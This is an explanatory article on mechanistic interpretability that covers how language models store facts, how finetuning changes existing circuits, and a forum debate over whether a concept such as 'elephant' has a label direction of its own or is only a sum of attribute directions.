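# Adding a new fact to a language model by finetuning: what happens to existing circuits, and where concepts live

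## What are features, circuits and facts inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions and encode whatever it has learned about the world. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers often use it to adapt a model to a task, but it can also add a fact, such as who owns a company that did not exist when the original training ended. Because the weights already encode the old facts, it is an open question what happens to those facts when a new one is added. It is also an open question whether the subject of the new fact is located in any one place in the network. Both questions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and discussing them requires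 some of its vocabulary.

### From tokens to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model in the Llama family splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention lets each token's vector draw on information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The feedforward part, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately.

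Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at every layer

new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output.

This running total is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is a vector called an activation, and the space containing a layer's activations is that layer's activation space. A ten-token sentence gives ten points in this space. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Running the model on a different input changes the activations but not the weights.

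### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French or how large an animal is. Single neurons, meaning single coordinates of a layer, tend to respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore usually look for features along directions in activation space, which may involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which every feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

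Reading a feature back out means taking the dot product of the activation with a chosen direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". If the dot product of the last token's activation with some fixed direction exceeds a threshold exactly when the subject is plural, that direction reads grammatical number. The direction a part of the network uses to measure activations is called its read direction, or readout, and it can differ from the direction along which the feature was written.

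The definition of a feature is less settled than this geometry suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but didn't commit to any of them. They wanted a definition that would count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture of the two, and found it hard to write one.

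A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and models appear to track far more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The price is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. Levine's illustration puts five features in a plane, with their directions 72° apart like the spokes of a pentagon. The readings follow from the cosines of the angles:

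| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the next layer ignores every reading below one half. It correctly identifies a single active feature. It also correctly identifies features 1 and 2 when both are active, although each reading is 1.31 instead of 1. When features 1 and 3 are active, it misses both and wrongly detects feature 2. When all five are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. A real activation space has thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but the errors still add up as more features become active. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features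 may be active on any one input.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

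### Circuits, and how to find them

A circuit is a set of weights that reads certain features and writes others to carry out one piece of the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit, much tidier than real ones, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the probability of "Prize".

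The main tool for finding features, circuits and facts is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run, layer or model to see what effect this has. For example, if copying an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

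What a transplant shows depends on its direction. Inserting activations from a good run into a spoiled one shows which parts are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting spoiled activations into a good run shows which parts are necessary. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the first test finds only the neuron, because restoring the head does nothing while "Peace" is still missing. The second test also finds the head and both words. But it can make a component look less important than it is, because some models contain backup components that do little until another component fails.

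### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the answer is Paris. To test whether a model has the fact, they give it the sentence without its last word and look at the probability the model assigns to "Paris".

Much of the work on where such facts sit begins with the feedforward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to view each of these layers as a memory. The layer has two weight matrices. The rows of the first are keys k₁, k₂ and so on, the rows of the second are values v₁, v₂ and so on, and for an input x the layer computes

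output = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

where f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each key is thus a read direction, and each value is what the layer writes when its key matches. One key in the paper responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a"; the matching value makes "while" the likely next word. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked experts to look at the texts that matched each key best. The experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, mostly shared last words in the lower layers and shared topics in the upper ones.

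A layer usually combines many "memories" rather than retrieving a single stored item. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single memory in it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching to find which layers matter for facts. They ran the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise on the subject's tokens, and a third time with the noise but with one activation restored to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feedforward outputs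 at that token accounted for most of the effect. Restoring them recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

That explains where information about the subject builds up, but not how it reaches the end of the sentence, where the model produces the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut the connections between tokens one group at a time in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The researchers also converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, as if it came from the final layer. In the later layers,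 close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although completing the prompt required only one fact.

These experiments led to what is now the standard account of recall. Early and middle feedforward layers add information about the subject at its last token, much of it irrelevant to the prompt. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then extract the matching answer from the subject's activation and copy it to that last token. Even in the models the account was based on, the researchers saw this kind of extraction in only about 70% of predictions. The heads that extracted answers often stored subject-answer pairs in their own weights too, so the feedforward layers are not the only place where facts are stored.

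Later work has supported the rough order of events but weakened the claim that a fact is stored in one particular place. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. Early feedforward layers mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention layers mattered more in models built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) searched for sets of layers that can prepare the subject's activation for the right answer but fail if any layer is removed. Most facts needed more than one layer. The sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vectors as a step, and they often skipped layers in between. For more than 80% of the facts, a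 second set deeper in the network also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use this second set, because it showed up only when the researchers blocked the first. Even if they don't, the need for several layers is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer.

### What finetuning changes

Finetuning changes a model's weights, and therefore the activations computed from them. For each batch of training text, the procedure computes a small adjustment to each weight that would make the text more probable, then applies it. Because the model processes unrelated prompts with many of the same weights, an adjustment made to learn one fact can also shift the activations for those prompts.

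Full finetuning leaves every weight free to move. A cheaper method came with *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x the output becomes, in the form that *BaLoRA* (2026) gives,

y = Wx + BAx.

A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. B usually starts at zero so that training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can add BA to W and run the model with no more computation than before.

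When r is 1, A is a single direction to read along and B is a single direction to write along. The update measures x along A and adds a proportional amount of B to the output. With a rank of 8, it can use up to eight of each. LoRA therefore limits how many directions a change can read and write in each matrix, but any input with a component along the read directions will generally get a different output, whether or not it concerns the new fact.

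### Two senses of "local"

People often call edits and finetuning "local", which can mean that the change leaves unrelated behaviour alone or that knowledge sits in a few identifiable places in the network. A model can have either property without the other.

Finetuning a single layer to add a fact can also change a model's answers about other subjects. Meng and colleagues finetuned one layer of GPT-J on one new statement at a time, as a baseline for their own editing method. The model learned to give the new answer, and the change had to be in that layer because no other weights were updated. But the model then got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong.

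Their editing method, ROME, made a much smaller calculated change to one feedforward matrix and left neighbouring facts mostly unchanged. Meng and colleagues took this as support for localized storage. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are often not the layers where editing works best. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because recall may need several steps in different layers, so an edit can succeed by intervening at any necessary step, wherever the knowledge itself is. If so, a fact may be spread over many layers and still be changed without disturbing much else, which makes a successful edit weak evidence about where the fact was.

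## Is a concept a sum of attributes or something with a direction of its own?

In the standard account of recall, later layers extract an answer from the activation at the subject's last token, so something in that activation must distinguish an elephant from a rhinoceros or a rabbit. It could be a label direction, which marks elephants whatever their attributes. Or the model might represent only attributes, such as size, greyness and furriness, and treat anything with the right amount of each as an elephant. In 2025, on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq described an imaginary model built entirely from attributes. A commenter called chanind objected that such a model would have no true elephant direction.

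### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq's model has a feature for each of a thousand animals. Their directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace of activation space, spanned by fifty directions for attributes like size, furriness and length of tail. Each animal is a particular setting of the fifty attributes. If the elephant direction has length 1 and the attribute directions are perpendicular, the squares of the elephant's fifty attribute values add up to 1. A typical value then has a magnitude of about 1/√50, or 0.14, and may be positive or negative.

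Some circuits in this model read animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read attribute directions, such as a circuit that might link a furry animal in the room to trouble for people with allergies. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies, so a circuit that reads it may store a fact about economic growth that has nothing to do with animals.

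The reading along the elephant direction is 1 when the text is about an elephant and typically about 0.14, positive or negative, when it is about a parrot. That is the usual overlap between unrelated directions in fifty dimensions, and a threshold can remove it. The overlap between "elephant" and "pink" is about as small, so the elephant direction is nearly perpendicular to each individual attribute, even though it is made up entirely of attributes.

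These estimates treat the animals' settings as random. An elephant and a rhinoceros share many attributes, so their directions would overlap much more, and a circuit for elephant facts would have to rely on the few attributes that differ.

### Why the features do not form a dictionary

Bushnaq designed the example to separate three assumptions that researchers often make together. One is that features are scalars, meaning that each feature i has a single number cᵢ(x) as its value on an input x. Another is that features are linearly represented, so that the dot product of the activation a(x) with some direction fᵢ approximately recovers that number:

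cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ · a(x).

The remaining assumption is that the features form a dictionary. A dictionary is a list of directions from which one can rebuild every activation as a weighted sum, and here the weights have to be the values of the features themselves:

a(x) = c₁(x) f₁ + c₂(x) f₂ + …

Bushnaq objected that people take the dictionary assumption to follow from the other two. In the animal model, the other two hold because every animal and every attribute has a single value that a dot product recovers. The dictionary assumption fails because the thousand animal features, weighted by their values, already add up to the whole activation, and so do the fifty attribute features. Adding both sums gives twice the activation.

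In an example with one animal and two attributes, the size and furriness directions are perpendicular, and an elephant has a size of 0.8 and a furriness of −0.6, meaning it is less furry than average. On a text about an elephant, circuits that read the elephant, size and furriness directions get 1, 0.8 and −0.6, respectively.

| Weights used | Elephant | Size | Furriness | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
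| Animal reading only | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Attribute readings only | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| All readings | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Half of each reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | (0.8, −0.6) |

Halving every weight corrects the total, but the weights no longer match what the circuits read. The circuit for elephant facts reads 1, of which the halved dictionary attributes 0.5 to the elephant entry, 0.32 to size and 0.18 to furriness. In the full example, the circuit would appear to be connected to "elephant" and to all fifty attributes, which together would supply half its input. A more elaborate way of calculating the weights can't solve the problem, because any set of weights that equal the readings gives too large a total.

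The choice of dictionary entries affects which circuits look simple in a diagram of the model's computation that uses those entries as nodes. If the entries are animals, the circuits for animal facts look simple, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, one to each animal. If the entries are attributes, the size circuit looks simple, but a circuit that makes rainbows more likely in response to cats in space has fifty connections to features like size and furriness. Both diagrams are accurate, but neither makes all the circuits easy to follow. Bushnaq concluded that different circuits can use different sets of directions, even within one layer, and suggested looking for the circuits first, by splitting up the weights.

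### The case for a label direction

chanind argued that the attributes are the real units of this model, and that the animals are just names for attributes that tend to occur together. If being large is part of what defines an elephant, the model can't represent a tiny elephant as an elephant that happens to be tiny. Nor can it distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk from a rabbit of the same description. For that it would need a direction that indicates "elephant" whatever the animal's attributes are.

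To support this, chanind pointed to a known problem with sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes separately. Ideally, the autoencoder would find "red" and "triangle", but it may instead learn a single entry for "red triangle".

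Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, explained why an autoencoder may learn an entry for a combination of features. Training usually penalises the sum of the weights the autoencoder uses, as well as its errors. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both at full strength adds 2 to that sum. An entry of length 1 that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a single weight of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Giving a common combination its own entry therefore lowers the penalty, and a rare feature may get no entry at all.

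Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a small network that compressed four features into two dimensions. The features formed two pairs, and each input contained one feature from each pair, as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape. The autoencoders mostly learned the four combinations rather than the separate features. They did somewhat better when 75% of inputs contained a single feature, but still often learned combinations. The setup favours this error because there are as many combinations as features. The researchers expected autoencoders to recover the separate features if there were more colours and shapes, because each combination would be rarer.

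By analogy, "elephant" would be like "red triangle", a combination that looks like a feature only because its parts often appear together, but this analogy leaves out the circuits that read the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, had used almost the same example, with red and blue squares and circles, to distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. They counted colour and shape as the true features because later layers read them independently. In the thousand-animals model, some later circuits read the elephant direction, so by the same standard that direction is a feature. "Red triangle" would be one too in a model with a circuit that read it.

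### Bushnaq's replies

Bushnaq answered the argument that attributes are the base units by comparing them to neurons. Neurons are base units in the same sense, since any feature in a network can be written as a combination of them. Yet describing a network neuron by neuron usually makes it very hard to understand, because its circuits read other directions. Likewise, the elephant direction would still be special even if we called the attributes basic, because circuits would still read it.

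The model can also represent unusual animals to some extent. A circuit that stores facts about tiny elephants can read the sum of the "tiny" and "elephant" directions. If tiny elephants were a separate species, the model could give them their own setting of the fifty attributes, as it does for any other animal.

To represent a rabbit with a few extra attributes, the model can add the attribute directions to the rabbit direction. Circuits for rabbit facts will still respond. A circuit that reads one of the added attributes will get 1 plus the value rabbits already have for it. If rabbits have a cuteness of 0.14, "cute" gives a reading of 1 and "cute rabbit" gives 1.14. Bushnaq didn't find it odd that "cute rabbit" registers as cuter than "cute" or "rabbit" alone, and compared this to associations in human thought.

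This also answers part of chanind's puzzle. If the model adds "tiny", "furry" and "pink" to both animals, the difference between the two activations is still exactly the difference between "elephant" and "rabbit". The puzzle is harder if the description replaces the animal's usual attribute values, but changing a few of them still has little effect. Suppose all fifty attributes count equally towards the elephant direction, and the description reverses four of them: size, furriness, greyness and the trunk. The other 46 still match, so the elephant reading falls from 1 to (46 − 4)/50, or 0.84. The elephant and the rabbit become indistinguishable only when all fifty values are the same.

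Bushnaq conceded that the model can't represent a rabbit with arbitrary attribute values or an elephant without attributes. But Bushnaq added that a model with random, meaningless feature directions can't combine an animal with arbitrarily many attributes either. In fifty dimensions, it could have at most about seven (√50) attributes active at once before interference became too large.

### Evidence from real models

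The thousand-animals model is imaginary, and evidence about real models bears on only parts of it. There is good evidence that shared attribute directions exist. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for 32 of them, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built each direction by taking ten pairs of opposites and averaging the differences between the paired words' activations. Then they compared the positions of 360 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from above 0.3 for the weakest direction to above 0.8 for the strongest.

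Later layers use these directions. Adding one of them to the activations at a word's tokens changed the model's answers about that word on other scales too, roughly in proportion to how much the directions overlapped. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" could also make the model more likely to judge a piano as soft. Real attributes are therefore less independent than the perpendicular ones in the worked example above.

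The overlaps also make it harder to identify things by attributes alone. Three dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the words' readings on all 32 scales, so the readings contain much less information than 32 independent numbers would. But the scales were broad, and a model may have many narrower attributes, such as having a trunk, that separate one animal from another. The correlations with human ratings don't show whether words also have labels, because the correlations could be just as high if every word had one.

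*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines a concept as a region of activation space where the readings along all of its attribute directions exceed certain thresholds. If a bird is something that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle is a bird that can also hunt, the eagle region lies inside the bird region. This definition is stricter than Bushnaq's weighted sum, in which a tiny elephant's other attributes can make up for its size. Under Xiong's definition, the tiny elephant falls outside any region that requires large size. chanind's objection applies here too, because two animals with identical readings always fall in the same regions.

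Xiong tested the idea on categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, and reported that the models' representations reflect how concepts nest and combine. GPT-4o selected the attributes and assigned them to animals. Xiong tested whether the representations fit a description in terms of attributes. They could fit it even if they also contained labels.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took 49,152 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2 Small and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each one from about four parts, drawn from a set of only 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check that descriptions of the parts were informative, the researchers gave another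 model the descriptions for one direction and asked it to pick that direction out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Einstein's direction looks partly like a sum of attributes, although the capital E describes his name rather than him. Across the whole dictionary, the parts explained about 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could include labels, attributes that the smaller list missed, or attributes that didn't fit into four parts. Both autoencoders learned from activations, so the result doesn't establish which directions GPT-2's circuits use. Leask and colleagues concluded that there may be no single correct list of units, and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

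### A model with both labels and attributes

Bushnaq's example proves that features can be scalar and linearly represented without forming a dictionary, but it doesn't show that real models are like this. Bushnaq guessed that the situation is common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is little reason for all of them to share one set of directions. The proof requires only that some circuits read animals and others read attributes, so chanind's objection doesn't undermine it. The objection does establish that a model without labels can't keep an animal's identity fixed while all of its attributes change.

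Adding labels would remove that limit, but Bushnaq didn't think it would make the dictionary assumption hold. In a variant of the example, the thousand animals occupy a hundred dimensions. Fifty are for the attributes, and in the other fifty each animal has a random direction that can serve as its label. Whether the features then form a dictionary depends on what the circuits read. If the circuits for animal facts read only the labels, a dictionary of fifty attributes and a thousand labels rebuilds each activation with the right weights. If they read the whole elephant direction, attributes included, they again connect to all fifty attributes as well as to the label.

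There is some reason to expect circuits to read both parts. Typical overlap between unrelated animals is about 0.14 in fifty dimensions and 0.10 in a hundred, so reading the whole direction reduces interference. chanind also acknowledged that a circuit meant to detect elephants might learn to detect "elephant plus grey". If the training data contained no pink elephants, training would not push the circuit to drop "grey". Even a model with an elephant label may therefore contain circuits that depend on an elephant's usual attributes. Adam Newgas, another participant in the discussion, sided with chanind and proposed using finetuning to show what a model without labels would lack.

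## What happens to the concept when the model is finetuned on a new fact?

Newgas asked what would happen if someone finetuned the model on which animals are worth a lot of points in Scrabble. This is a good example because the score depends on the spelling of the animal's name rather than the animal's attributes. If "elephant" is more than a collection of attributes, the existing circuits and those that form during finetuning should share something that isn't an attribute. Newgas argued that they wouldn't share anything like that in a model without label directions.

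### The argument

Suppose the original model has stored the fact that elephants are afraid of mice. Without an elephant label, the circuit for this fact, like every other circuit for elephant facts, has to check for "grey and big and mammal" and the rest of the attributes. Newgas accepted that this combination of attributes is special and that describing the circuits this way would be accurate, though long-winded.

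Finetuning then adds the Scrabble scores. One way to do this is to squeeze another feature into the activation space. The old features might rotate a little to make room, but the existing circuits would keep working almost as before.

Newgas objects that the existing circuits would be "too unchanged". The finetuning data contains nothing about animals' fears, so the fear circuit would keep checking for "grey and big and mammal". Some circuits that form during finetuning would check for the same attributes plus "high-scoring". An interpretability tool that had identified "grey and big and mammal" as "elephant" in the original model would have difficulty, because different circuits would use different combinations for the same animal. In a model with an elephant label, the old and new circuits would both read the label, along with various attributes, so one could say what they had in common.

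### The argument in numbers

Let g, b and m be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "grey", "big" and "mammal". Each attribute has a strength of 1 if present and 0 if absent. The elephant's activation is g + b + m. The fear circuit takes the dot product of the activation with g + b + m and fires when the result is above 2, so it needs all three attributes. A single neuron can do this by subtracting 2 from the dot product and setting negative results to zero.

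Real circuits may be less tidy. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies small networks that compute the AND of every possible pair of inputs (4,950 pairs for 100 inputs) with a limited number of neurons. The resulting circuits are dense, meaning a neuron can contribute to many ANDs at once, and its read direction need not correspond to any one combination of inputs.

Finetuning adds a perpendicular direction s for "high-scoring". The letters of "elephant" are worth 13 points, so if anything above 10 counts as high, the elephant's activation becomes g + b + m + s. The old circuit doesn't read s, so its reading is still 3. A new circuit that reads g + b + m + s and fires above 3 gets a reading of 4, so it fires.

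A rhino is also a big grey mammal, but "rhino" is worth only 8 points, so its activation is still g + b + m. Both circuits get a reading of 3, which is enough for the old one but not for the new one. (The old circuit responded to rhinos before finetuning too, because three attributes can't tell them apart from elephants. A more realistic model would also use attributes like having a trunk.)

Rotating the old features slightly makes little difference to the old circuit. If g, b and m each turned by 10° into dimensions that the circuit doesn't read, its reading for an elephant would fall from 3 to 3 × cos 10°, or about 2.95.

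Newgas didn't explain why a new circuit would read s as well as the other attributes. One reason is that each training example changes a read direction by a multiple of that example's activation. A circuit that forms in response to texts about elephants therefore tends to read everything in the elephant's activation, including s, until training on other examples makes it ignore some of it.

The old and new read directions are close together. The cosine of the angle between them is 3/(√3 × 2), or 0.87. If the elephant had started with fifty equally strong attributes instead of three, the cosine would be √(50/51), or 0.99, an angle of about 8°. A tool that merged any directions with a cosine above 0.95 would then report that both circuits read the same feature.

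How much harm this does depends on the thresholds. An animal that matches the elephant on all fifty original attributes but isn't high-scoring gets 98% of the elephant's reading in the new circuit. Unless the threshold is set for a nearly perfect match, the circuit will respond to that animal too, and merging the two directions will cause few errors. But the directions move further apart with more finetuning. After fifty new facts of this kind, the newest circuits would read a hundred attributes, and the cosine between their read direction and that of the oldest circuits would be 0.71.

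### What is left without the attributes

Newgas described a "normal" model as one that still has "a residual notion of an elephant" after you take away all the facts about elephants. This suggests a test. For each circuit, take the read direction r and remove its component along every attribute:

residual = r − (r·g)g − (r·b)b − (r·m)m − (r·s)s.

The circuits share a notion of an elephant, in Newgas's sense, if both residuals are nonzero and point the same way. In the model without labels, both residuals are zero. Suppose instead that the model has an elephant label e, perpendicular to all the attributes. If the old circuit reads e + g + b + m and the new one reads e + g + b + m + s, both residuals are e.

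The formula works only when the attributes are perpendicular. If they overlap, one has to remove the entire subspace they span. This makes the test hard to apply to a real model, because superposition lets a model track more attributes than it has dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 attributes are enough to span the whole space if none of them is a combination of the others. Removing that space would leave nothing, even if the model had an elephant label. But if the list of attributes is too short and leaves out "has a trunk", the trunk direction will survive in both circuits and look like a label.

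The test also has to use the directions that circuits read. Finding a residual in the activations wouldn't be enough, because the model might not use a structure that is present there, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

Even when the test finds no residual, removing only s, the feature that finetuning added, leaves both circuits with the same read direction, g + b + m. These three attributes aren't specific to elephants, since a rhino has them too, but a combination of fifty attributes can single out elephants. That combination is then as good a candidate for "elephant" as it was before finetuning.

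Another participant in the discussion suggested describing each input in the simplest available terms, so that a very cute bunny would be "bunny" plus some extra "cute" rather than a long list of attributes or other animals. The same approach works for circuits. The shortest description of the new circuit is that it reads what the old circuit reads, the old elephant direction, plus s, which takes two terms instead of 51.

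Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as having a concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. Linear representation means that features are linearly embedded in the activations, and linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover them. In the model without labels, "elephant" is accessible, because a dot product with g + b + m measures it. But if we write the activation as a sum of attributes, the sum has no separate term for "elephant". Newgas and chanind wanted such a term, while Bushnaq thought it was enough that circuits read the direction.

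### The pink elephant

The two kinds of model behave differently when an elephant has an unusual attribute. If the text describes a pink elephant, and "pink" replaces "grey" in the activation, the word "elephant" is still worth 13 points, so s is present. In the model with labels, the rhino has its own label, perpendicular to e.

| Circuit reads | Fires above | Grey elephant | Pink elephant | Grey rhino |
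|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model without labels** | | | | |
| g + b + m (old) | 2 | 3, fires | 2 | 3, fires |
| g + b + m + s (new) | 3 | 4, fires | 3 | 3 |
| **Model with labels** | | | | |
| e (old) | 0.5 | 1, fires | 1, fires | 0 |
| e + s (new) | 1.5 | 2, fires | 2, fires | 0 |
| e + g (old, also reads grey) | 1.5 | 2, fires | 1 | 1 |

Neither circuit recognises the pink elephant without labels, but with them, circuits that read e recognise an elephant of any colour. The example exaggerates this difference because it uses only three attributes and strict thresholds. With fifty equal attributes, an elephant that has lost only its greyness still gives 98% of the usual reading along the old elephant direction. The label matters more as more attributes change. If half of the fifty were reversed, the reading along the old direction would be zero, but the reading along the label would stay the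 same.

The last row of the table shows the "elephant plus grey" circuit that chanind described. How much such a circuit relies on grey depends on its training. Suppose its read direction starts at zero and is trained by gradient descent on squared error to give a reading of 1 for grey elephants. Leaving out other attributes, a grey elephant's activation is e + g, and the read direction ends up as (e + g)/2. The reading is then 1 for a grey elephant, but 0.5 for a pink elephant or a grey animal of any other kind.

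Pink elephants in the training data would correct this, but other grey animals also help. If the circuit is also trained to give a reading of 0 for N other grey animals, each with its own label, its weight on grey is 1/(N + 2). The reading for a pink elephant is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 0.67 with one other grey animal and 0.9 with eight. A circuit can therefore come to depend almost entirely on the label without any examples of pink elephants, if the training data includes enough other grey animals.

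This also affects Newgas's comparison. If an old circuit reads e + g and a new one reads e + g + s, the cosine between them is 0.82, so a tool that compares whole read directions has the same problem in a model with labels. It can find the common label only if it is given the attributes to remove.

### An older version of the idea

Bushnaq's imaginary model reminded Newgas of a "classic article" which argued that a key feature of thought is forming concepts of things independently of the properties we learn about them. This may be Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008), which compares two simple networks for sorting invented objects called bleggs and rubes. A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains the metal vanadium. A typical rube is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow and contains palladium. The networks use an object's observed attributes to predict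 the rest.

One network connects every attribute directly to every other. If an object is furred and egg-shaped, this network can settle into a state where "glows" and "contains vanadium" are also active, even though no unit stands for "blegg". The other network connects each attribute only to a central unit, which stands for whether the object is a blegg or a rube. Observed attributes activate the central unit, which then activates the other attributes.

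Adding a new fact takes more new connections in the network without a central unit. With five attributes, that network has ten connections, and a sixth attribute needs five more, one to each of the others. The network with a central unit has five connections and needs only one more, which links the new attribute to the same unit as the old ones. Similarly, old and new circuits would both read the same label in Newgas's "normal" model.

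Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is closer to the network with a central unit, because that design is faster and needs far fewer connections as the number of attributes grows. That saving doesn't carry over directly to a language model. A neuron in a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 input weights whether it reads a label or a sum of fifty attributes. The long list that Newgas found annoying makes the circuit harder to describe but not necessarily larger. A later commenter on the essay called its assumptions about the brain dated and suggested that the cortex is more like a sparsely connected version of the other network, in which "blegg" is one more part that can activate others.

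The central unit still partly depends on a blegg's usual attributes, because nothing would activate it if an object had none of them. The unit adds continuity because it can keep its old connections while gaining new ones.

### Bushnaq's replies

Bushnaq agreed that a tool would be bad if it treated the old and new circuits as reading the same feature. A good tool would show two circuits that read related but distinct directions. Bushnaq hadn't thought of this problem before and considered it a good example of something to watch for when interpreting circuits.

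But Bushnaq denied that the problem is specific to models without labels. Finetuning can also move a label. Suppose the model learns a new feature that often occurs with elephants, and its direction is 72.5° from the elephant label, giving an overlap of cos 72.5°, or 0.30. If the label moves 10° away from the new feature, the overlap falls to 0.13, which reduces interference by more than half. An old circuit that still reads along the label's original direction gets cos 10°, or 98.5%, of its previous reading, so the move barely affects it.

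A circuit that forms during finetuning may then read the new direction, while the old circuit keeps reading the original one. The cosine between the two directions is 0.985, slightly lower than the 0.99 in the fifty-attribute example. This mismatch would be about as hard to detect as Newgas's with a tool that compares only cosines.

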